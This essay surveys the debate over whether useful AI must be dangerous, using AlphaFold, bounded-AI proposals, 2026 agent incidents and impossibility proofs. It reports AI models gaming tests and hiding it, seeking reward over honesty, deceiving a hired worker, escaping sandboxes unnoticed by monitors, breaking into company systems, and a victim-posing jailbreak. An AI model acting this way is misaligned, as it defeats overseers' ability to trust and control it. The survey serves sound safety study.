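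In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. On the contest's summed score, it got 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 newly published protein chains with no close match in its training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms.

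The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for this work (*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, 2024). The other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer.

### What AlphaFold had contributed by 2026

By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's free, public *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held more than 260 million predictions. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used it by late 2025, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold*. AlphaFold 2 helped reveal the shape of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which biologists had been unable to determine for decades. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

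Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on research by comparing two groups of proteins. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database, so AlphaFold added little for those. It supplied the first structures for the rest. Basic research on this second group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the first. Early-stage drug research did not shift towards the second group in the three years after the release, though the data were noisy and drug companies don't publish all their tests.

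AlphaFold also did not replace experiments. Biologists kept solving structures at almost the same rate, often using its predictions as a starting point. The Innovation Growth Lab, whose study Google DeepMind supported, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Both findings can be true because the researchers who adopted the tool may already have been more productive than their colleagues. The lab calls the effect on patents and clinical work "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*.

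AlphaFold is therefore plainly useful, though it has not yet transformed medicine.

### The claim that AlphaFold refutes

AlphaFold is passively safe. Its training rewarded it for predicting the positions of atoms correctly, and never for anything that happened after someone used a prediction. It learned from proteins rather than from human writing, so it has no model of people that it could use to manipulate them. Even if training had given it hostile aims, it could only predict the wrong positions, and experimenters could discover the error. It comes closer to being safe whatever its values than the counterfactual oracle or the myopic agent does.

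AlphaFold is a counterexample to the dilemma's third premise, that a job worth doing takes a great deal of general ability. Scientists had tried for 50 years to predict protein structures without success, and a program that can do nothing else managed it. The usefulness threshold for this job therefore lies below the danger threshold.

A narrow system such as AlphaFold refutes the claim that every system superhuman at something useful is dangerous, but a pocket calculator refutes it too. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote in 2014 that calculators already beat people at arithmetic and chess programs beat them at chess. He thought the profound issues arise only with machines general enough to replace humans "across the board". AlphaFold is a more impressive example than the calculator because few people would have guessed that such a narrow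 system could solve such a hard scientific problem.

Yudkowsky does not hold the refuted claim either. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, he wrote that he might allow one exception, for AIs that are trained only to solve biological problems, never see internet text and stay too weak to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated the ban at all.

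He does claim that any system able to carry out a pivotal act is too capable to be passively safe. AlphaFold is not a counterexample, because it can't carry out a pivotal act. Even a hundred similar programs for other sciences would not refute the claim unless one of them could be used to stop other developers from building dangerous AI.

However, AlphaFold weakens one argument for the claim. The argument, made on Arbital, is that a general intelligence would have no separate modules, so its designers could not make it strong in one field and weak in another. Designers can avoid that problem by building a narrow system instead. Whether a narrow system could carry out a pivotal act depends on the act, and the general argument about architecture can't settle that.

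### Deep Blue, ChatGPT and the choice of threshold

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that narrow systems have small effects, and contrast Deep Blue with ChatGPT. They add that AIs able to reshape the world by themselves are "liable to be more general still".

The contrast between Deep Blue and ChatGPT overstates how much narrowness limits a system's impact, because Deep Blue only played chess, and even a perfect chess move has very little economic value. AlphaFold is about as narrow but works on a more valuable problem, and it has had a much larger effect on science. That effect is still far smaller than the one people expect from general AI, so these examples loosely fit the pattern that narrower systems have less impact.

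Narrowness may not be the only limit on what systems like AlphaFold can do for medicine. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that molecular problems are the easiest for such models and the furthest removed from the diseases people want to cure. A general system could help with more of the steps in between. But some of those steps need data from living bodies, which accumulate only as fast as those bodies age, and a more general AI would have to wait for them too.

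The smallpox vaccine did only one thing, yet it ended a disease that had killed people for thousands of years. Stopping AI developers is harder because they would work to defeat the attempt, which a virus cannot do, so the size of the economic effect is also not quite the point.

*AGI Ruin* contains a better argument, based on how narrow systems learn. AlphaFold learned from a large archive of solved protein structures, and its designers could check every practice prediction against the right answer. A system that can't generalise far beyond its training needs a lot of this kind of practice. By this argument, AlphaFold's training method is poorly suited to a pivotal act such as burning all GPUs, because there are no successful examples to learn from and nobody could make a thousand failed attempts without people noticing.

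A defender could answer that the job might break into parts, some of which have examples. An AlphaFold for nanotechnology would design tiny machines superbly and do nothing else. People would supply the plan and the machines would carry it out. *AGI Ruin* objects that machines sent to destroy GPUs would have to work in an "incredibly complicated open environment", so designing them would take much more than predicting shapes. The objection is plausible but not conclusive, since people once had similar doubts about protein folding. Yudkowsky says critics asked how even a superintelligence could solve that problem without planet-sized computers, and that he heard less from them after AlphaFold 2.

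AlphaFold did something very useful, and critics of bounded designs answered that it had not saved the world. Yudkowsky had set that standard in his notes of 2016 and 2017, before DeepMind launched the first version of AlphaFold in 2018, so the critics did not raise it in response to AlphaFold. *AGI Ruin* also gives two replies to people who suggest using AI only for some safe job X. Sometimes X requires dangerous abilities, but more often X is safe and does nothing to stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI. The second reply applies to AlphaFold, and it grants that a system can be both safe and valuable.

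So the threshold has not moved, but the word "useless" in the slogan is misleading because it means "no help with a pivotal act". People who don't think AI must perform a pivotal act, perhaps because they expect governments to control dangerous projects, have no reason to accept that standard. For them, a bounded system is useful if it provides enough of what people want from AI, and AlphaFold provides some of it.

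### Capability in many dimensions

In *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), a post from the AI risk research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz tries to turn examples like AlphaFold into a general strategy. The post treats capability as many separate abilities, each with its own level, instead of a single quantity. Some combinations of abilities are dangerous, but Mateusz conjectures that others, in a "Goldilocks Zone", could deliver a large share of the benefits of superintelligence without being catastrophic. A system in this zone would be very strong in some abilities and weak in others.

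A simple example shows why the number of dimensions matters. Suppose a system has only two abilities, biology and planning, each rated from 0 to 10. It is useful if its biology rating is at least 8, and dangerous if both ratings are at least 5.

| System | Biology | Planning | Useful | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at both | 4 | 4 | No | No |
| Moderate at both | 6 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Strong at both | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
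| Strong at biology only | 9 | 1 | Yes | No |

If developers improve both abilities together, their system becomes dangerous before it becomes useful. Someone who measured capability on a single scale would conclude that no level of capability is both useful and safe, and would miss the last row, where AlphaFold belongs.

The extra dimension doesn't always help. If the job also needs a planning rating of 6, every system that can do it is dangerous. A Goldilocks Zone exists only if at least one of the abilities that make a system dangerous is unnecessary for the job. This seems doubtful for a pivotal act that involves outwitting people.

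Even where the zone exists, developers have to be able to reach it. Mateusz's evidence that an AI can have some abilities without others includes OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that answered questions at PhD level but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. This is poor evidence that such gaps last, because general models have since improved enough to prove major theorems. The evidence from humans is mixed. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence, but someone with dyscalculia can struggle with arithmetic and be able in other areas.

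Mateusz also describes which abilities several bounded systems would need and which they would have to lack. For example, an AI that looks for new drugs would have to understand the scientific literature, design laboratory tests and correct faults as they arise, but it should not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. This combination is much harder to achieve than AlphaFold's, since a system that learns to read papers and fix experiments has to learn a lot about language and planning. The post discusses, perhaps not entirely seriously, a proposal to train the scientist AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate the scientist AI's medical findings into English and refuse to translate anything else.

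The post calls a field high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. It says such fields are common, and its examples include medical research, psychotherapy and self-driving cars. It rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though a bounded system might do parts of the work that people can check. AlphaFold succeeded in a field where the beneficial and dangerous abilities were easy to separate, so its success is weak evidence about many of the fields where people most want help.

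Mateusz admits that the zone may not exist. Its size and stability are unknown, and a system inside it could leave it if the system learned more or if people modified it. A commenter objected that even a successful bounded system would not stop others from building stronger ones. The commenter concluded that such a system should aim at a pivotal act. Mateusz hopes instead that a profitable and demonstrably safe alternative would make the race to AGI less attractive, but he concedes that the biggest labs are not interested in systems made safe by their bounds.

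### When people misuse a narrow system

Passive safety protects people from a system's own aims, but users can still do harm with the system. Mateusz distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the larger system it belongs to, and says only that AlphaFold won't cause an existential catastrophe "on its own". In the table above, a person rated 6 for planning and a tool rated 9 for biology are dangerous together, although the tool is rated only 1 for planning.

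Biology offers many chances for misuse because the same knowledge often serves both medicine and weapons. In September 2026, EMBL-EBI opened a pandemic preparedness portal containing protein structures from viruses that matter to human health. One new set of predicted structures covered 2,812 viruses and viral strains. The portal is meant to help people develop vaccines and antiviral drugs, but understanding how a viral protein works could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

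Models that design proteins are a greater concern than models that predict their shapes, because a design is closer to something a person can make. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, designs proteins that bind to chosen targets. It is as narrow as AlphaFold and also has no goal of harming anyone, but a malicious user could choose a harmful target.

This argument concerns what such tools make possible and is not evidence that anyone has used one in an attack. A design still has to work in a laboratory, and Hill and Stein's results suggest that this is a serious obstacle. Several years of free access to protein structures had not yet produced a visible increase in early drug research on the newly solved proteins. A person trying to build a weapon would face many of the same slow steps, though perhaps fewer than a drug developer, because a weapon doesn't have to pass a clinical trial.

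Developers can also address misuse of a narrow model without giving it good aims, which is the remedy the dilemma is about. They can restrict who uses the model, check what users ask for, or leave dangerous data out of its training. But restricting access makes the model less useful to honest researchers, many of whom rely on free and open tools. The most dangerous biological models may therefore involve a trade-off between safety and usefulness even though they have no aims.

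### Competition from general models

Narrow systems might also stop being worth building if general models learned to do the same jobs, which would be a case of competitive insufficiency. The evidence from biology so far is mixed.

On specific technical tasks, specialised models are still ahead. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) cites a November 2025 study in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active genes are and which mutations change that activity. Further training on the particular task may close the gap. AlphaFold's own successors are narrow too. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind's work, reported that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to proteins. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands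 on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes how researchers in May used another specialised program, ESMFold2, to produce a protein atlas that goes well beyond AlphaFold's.

General language models have advanced most on work that involves reading and reasoning. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 of them on subjects including genetics, cloning and virology, and found dramatic improvement between late 2022 and April 2025. *LifeSciBench*, a set of professional biology tasks from OpenAI, compares five models. GPT-Rosalind, a language model that OpenAI adapted for the life sciences, does best, passing 36.1% of the tasks.

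GPT-Rosalind is specialised in a different sense from AlphaFold. It can read, write and help to make decisions about experiments, so the reasons AlphaFold is passively safe do not apply to it. If drug companies come to prefer such systems, biology will have specialised AI that is no longer narrow.

Google's decision to dissolve the AlphaFold team is weak evidence that narrow systems can't compete. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, links the decision to Google's focus on Gemini, its general model. But Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), reports that many of the researchers had moved more than a year earlier, and that the database and prediction server remain available. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the decision, because the team had largely solved the problem it set itself. Other problems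 remain open, such as how proteins change shape as they work, and researchers elsewhere have taken up the program's methods.

A general model can affect how safe a narrow one is without outperforming it. A language-model agent that can run AlphaFold can combine the predictions with its own ability to plan and deal with people. In the two-ability example, an agent rated 6 for planning and 4 for biology is safe until someone gives it a tool rated 9 for biology.

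## Current language models as evidence

Language models test the safety-capability dilemma more directly than AlphaFold does, because they are general. By 2024 the best ones, trained mainly to predict text, could write programs, translate, explain tax law and pass professional exams, without a separate module for each skill. They also showed little sign of having goals of their own, since a chatbot answered a question and then did nothing until somebody asked another.

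There were mild exceptions. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, testers prompted it to reason aloud while it tried to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle that keeps robots out of websites. It reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and it told the worker it had a vision impairment. The model did deceive the worker, but to complete a task the testers had set.

The models therefore fit poorly with the critics' argument against oracles. They were close to oracles and had general ability, but lacked the lasting goals that the critics expected to come with it.

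### Prediction and agency

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered an explanation in 2023 that treats intelligence and agency as separate things. On his account, a model's intelligence grows with the computation and data used to build it, and nearly all of both go into training it to predict text. He put the share of computation at 99.9%. The further training that turns this predictor into a chatbot or an agent is a thin layer on top. Barak called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies most of the system's intelligence.

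His reason was that a model can learn very quickly from stored text, which already contains the right answer to every prediction. A model that had to act and wait for a reward could not take the 3.6 trillion training steps in Barak's example, because at one step a second they would last more than 100,000 years.

Barak accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, and he did not think his argument solved the alignment problem. But his argument is relevant to the dilemma's premise that only the limit keeps a system safe. If a model can become very intelligent without acquiring aims, its lack of aims may also keep it safe.

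However, a component's share of the computation is a poor guide to how much it affects the system's behavior, because a small part can direct the whole, as a rudder does a ship. And if the layer that turns a predictor into an agent is thin, it is easy to add, so anyone who has a strong predictor is close to having a strong agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. On some programming tasks, it wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid this code from them. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating that nobody caught.

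Cheating on a programming task is very different from pursuing a lasting goal. It also doesn't show whether the drive to cheat came from the extra training or from the human writing the model had learned to imitate. Researchers would have to follow one model through its training to find out.

### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked whether the model did what its developers wanted or what its grader rewarded. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work during training.

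The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model's behaviour alone cannot show which of the two it follows. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then did a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

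| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though by different amounts. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, its behaviour changed comparatively little.

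This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the disputed point, because the later training changed what the model acted on as well as how well it performed. Developers have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so Barak's figure of 99.9% may be out of date. But OpenAI did not release these versions of the model, and wanting a high score on the current task is much less alarming than wanting power.

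The result also supports the premise that builders cannot rely on a system's aims. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that seeks reward acts the same as one that shares its developers' intentions, so developers cannot distinguish them by their scores. Training against bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders penalise. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

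### From chatbots to agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft, Google and xAI announced their own agents within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers did.

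The shift from models that advise to models that act supports the competitive objection to tools and oracles, and Gwern's prediction in particular. No law kept agents off the market, and the leading companies all made the shift once their models were good enough. The step was small, as Barak's thin layer would suggest.

However, OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. This fits Drexler's view that competition gives people little reason to give up strategic decisions, although he expected many separate services and the companies built general models instead. The change also does not test Byrnes's reply, because no government had tried to limit developers to building oracles.

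### How useful the models are

AI companies often propose AI research, including alignment research, as the important job for their systems. OpenAI gives alignment research as one reason for building an automated researcher, which could also work on safety and on defences against dangerous agents. How well agents do this work therefore bears on the premise that a job worth doing takes a great deal of general ability.

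Current language models do very well on tasks with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. On METR's largely software tasks, it reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

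The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individuals, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be between about 12 and 62 hours.

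Agents do less well on real work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's November follow-up, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that people gave them, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that agents doing real work at OpenAI succeed four times out of five on tasks of up to about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmark scores suggests a limit 33 times longer. Agents could still complete nearly half of much longer tasks, because reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer. Some of the difference may arise because people give agents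 vague or impossible tasks, which benchmarks leave out.

A system too unreliable for important work may still be able to do damage, because unreliability matters less for harm than for useful work. A researcher gains little from an agent whose results are wrong half the time unless they are easy to check, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who tries a hundred times will succeed at least once 99% of the time. Failed attacks do alert defenders, so the attacker's real advantage is smaller.

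The agents' greatest weakness is judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this work in a year.

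Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined this weakness in more detail. For each of two unpublished AI papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Each paper's original authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both reviewers firmly rejected the results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

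The agents began well, proposing directions close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

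Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software gave much the same result. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

These failures support the premise about general ability, at least for research. The models were skilled at engineering but lacked the broad judgement that research also requires, and a narrow system would lack it too. The failures also show that general models have uneven abilities, as Mateusz's view of capability as having many dimensions suggests, though nobody chose this combination of abilities for its safety.

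An agent that cannot do research alone can still speed it up. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

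If current models already help people build stronger AI, they are doing important work under human direction, which counts against calling them useless. But unless they give the same help to alignment research, this work makes competitive insufficiency worse, because rivals improve faster.

### Harm that has occurred

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated without permission. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

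The same month, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how agents in another cybersecurity evaluation took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the agents misused that access in a small number of runs.

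These incidents bear most clearly on the premise about aims. The operators did not intend the behaviour, and the motive METR found at Hugging Face resembles the reward-seeking in o3. They also show that an intended limit can fail in practice, since people had believed the agents at OpenAI were isolated.

Current language models are weaker evidence for the premise that a useful system could cause a catastrophe. The agents harmed a company and individuals, but people discovered what had happened, stopped it and carried on. An agent that can break into one company's computers may be far from able to disable a country or resist a determined effort to shut it down.

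AISI's case is the closest small-scale example of the dilemma, because the freedom that made the test realistic also made the harm possible. But AISI could limit that freedom without removing it entirely. It paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

### Monitoring as a limit

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and written reasoning, and stops it if something looks wrong. Because the monitor limits a general agent, its reliability helps determine whether people can get the agent's work without the danger.

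*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

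This is good evidence for the premise that the ability a job requires can also be used for harm. A model that can solve hard problems without written reasoning is more useful, but it also leaves less text for a monitor to check. A monitor that was adequate for last year's model may therefore fail on this year's.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (sealed computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about one run in six there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still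 considers monitoring useful.

The test measures what a model can do when told to escape. In November 2026, Anthropic's own assessment of what Mythos 5.2 is likely to do rated the risk of high-stakes unsafe behaviour as low.

This rating and the refusals in AISI's test count against the premise that only a limit can keep a system safe. They suggest that developers can also improve how a model behaves. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a government test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Some of the good behaviour may therefore occur because the model suspects a test, and Anthropic says that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

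### Earlier predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that AIs would get better at breaking out of their assigned roles as developers trained them on harder problems. The incidents of 2026 support this prediction. Barak had expected developers to build agents on top of predictors for work such as programming and trading, and they did. The events that followed are also consistent with his view, since he never claimed that the added agent layer would be safe. AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to erode, and by December it was measuring that erosion.

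These successes do not settle the dilemma, because its central prediction is about systems strong enough for a pivotal act. Nobody has tried to carry out a pivotal act with a current model, and the research failures suggest that no current model could do the alignment work that some people propose instead.

Agents could break into a company before they could design a convincing experiment, which is discouraging for people who hope to use general models for alignment research. If the abilities needed for catastrophe also arrive before good research judgement, there will be no stage at which models can automate alignment research but are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. The break-ins are only weak evidence for this, because models may need to improve more to go from break-ins to catastrophe than from rejected papers to good ones.

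### Wide use without a catastrophe

People have used language models on an enormous scale, and no catastrophe has followed. This is only weak evidence that the critics are wrong about danger, because they also expect systems below the danger threshold to cause no catastrophe.

Suppose somebody gives equal odds to two hypotheses. Under the first, current models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and under the second they have none. After three years without a catastrophe, the probability of the first hypothesis falls only from 50% to about 49%. A critic who thinks recent models were too weak to be catastrophic would put the yearly chance far below 1%, so those three years would give them even less reason to change their mind.

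The number of conversations adds little evidence, because nearly all of them test the same thing. A billion requests for recipes and computer code do not show what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to escape human control. Most of those conversations also took place while a company could retrain or withdraw the model. A model that seeks approval, or waits for a better chance to escape, would behave well under those conditions.

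The record shows that current models, with their present safeguards and in the situations people have put them in, have not had the ability, the opportunity and the aims to cause a catastrophe all at once. It cannot show which of these was missing. If the models lacked the ability, they were passively safe, and their record is little evidence of how safe their successors will be, whereas the record is more encouraging if they lacked bad aims. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to give a capable model what looks like a real opportunity without making it suspect a test, and AISI's results suggest that this is becoming harder.

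## Mathematical proofs that safety and capability conflict

A mathematical proof could show whether the safety-capability dilemma holds for models much stronger than today's, which experiments on current models cannot do. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim to prove that some kind of safety conflicts with some kind of capability. A few of the proofs contain errors. More often the theorem is sound, but "safe" or "capable" means something different in it than in the dilemma.

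### A system that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that either answers a question or says it doesn't know. They call the system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

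The proof adapts arguments that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s. It involves an accurate system, A, that people consult about whether computer programs finish or run for ever, and a program, G, with three steps.

1. Ask A whether G always finishes.
2. If A says yes, run for ever.
3. If A says anything else, stop.

If A answered yes, G would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so G reaches the third step and stops. "No" would also be wrong, so A has to answer that it doesn't know. But anyone who assumes that A never errs can follow this reasoning to conclude that G stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

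This version works only if A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. In the full proof, G receives a program P and a purported record of A's run on P, instead of running A. If the record is genuine and ends with A answering that P always finishes, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise G stops. Suppose there were a genuine record of A approving G. Given G and that record as input, G would have to return something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A has no chance of approving G, even if its answers are partly random.

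Nobody needs to know whether G finishes, since its only purpose is to contradict A. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve very many interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which consult an AI about themselves may become plausible as AI becomes more general. Their theorem also covers harm. Suppose G does something harmful if A classifies it as harmless, and otherwise stops. A cannot classify G as harmless, so G stops and does no harm. A cautious user would still refuse to run G, but would lose nothing because G does nothing useful.

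The same trick works on people. A program could ask Alice, a mathematician who never errs, whether it finishes, and run for ever if she says yes. Alice would have to stay silent, while an AI that assumed she never errs could give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than AI in general. The theorem also depends on what people believe about A. If nobody trusted A, nobody could use its accuracy to prove that G finishes, so A's silence would no longer count as a failure, even though A had not changed.

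Two variations show that the result doesn't depend on infinite running times or perfect certainty. The first shows that for any time limit *T*, there is a program that a person can easily prove will not stop within *T* steps, but A cannot say so unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. The second allows A to state probabilities that are wrong by up to 25 percentage points. Even then, there is a program that finishes at least 99% of the time but for which A always answers that it doesn't know.

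Accuracy in this sense is still a poor measure of safety. Wrongly answering that G would finish would not cause a catastrophe, and people rely on many systems that sometimes make mistakes. Perfect accuracy would not be enough either, because some true answers are dangerous, such as a valid method for breaking a widely used cipher. The standard of usefulness is also far higher than the dilemma requires, since a system could fail on G and still design a vaccine.

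### Advice that an attacker can also read

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts from a familiar problem with chatbots. An attacker could get information that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give by posing as the likely victim. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But when the user claimed to expect a coworker to do this to them and asked what tactics to watch for, the model described several.

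The model is a game between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI gives advice that both can read. In one example, the defender can guard only one of two doors. The table shows how much she loses.

| | Attacker tries door A | Attacker tries door B |
|---|---|---|
| She guards door A | 0 | 1 |
| She guards door B | 3 | 0 |

Her best strategy is to choose at random, guarding door A three-quarters of the time. She then loses 0.75 on average whichever door the attacker tries. The attacker's best strategy is to try door A a quarter of the time, so that she loses 0.75 on average whichever door she guards.

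Anyone can solve this game, but in a game with thousands of moves it is hard to work out which moves are worth using. Mattsson and colleagues assume that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations but perhaps not the whole game. They prove that, in almost all games of this kind, the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's. It shows him which of his moves are good replies, and simple equations then tell him how often to use each. It follows that no AI can meet three conditions together:

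- It always tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker cannot find his.
- Both of them get the same advice and can interpret it equally well.

An AI can meet any two of these conditions by advising the defender privately, advising everyone or saying nothing. The last option depends on some games being too hard for the attacker to solve without help, which computer scientists believe but have not proved.

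The theorem measures harm by what the attacker can work out, not by how much damage he does. A defender who follows the advice loses at most 0.75 on average, however much the attacker knows, so only defenders who don't follow it are at risk. For example, a defender who guards each door half the time loses 0.5 on average to an attacker who always tries door B, but 0.75 to one who has worked out his best strategy. Mattsson and colleagues say it is unclear from their model of limited computing power how large the trade-off is.

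They also show that an AI can sometimes avoid this trade-off by choosing which facts to reveal. For example, a game might have four equally likely situations. In two of them, a defender who knows the situation always wins, and in the other two, an attacker who knows it always wins. If both players know everything, or neither knows anything, each wins half the time. If the AI announces the situation only when doing so favours the defender, the defender wins all of those games and half of the others, or three-quarters overall.

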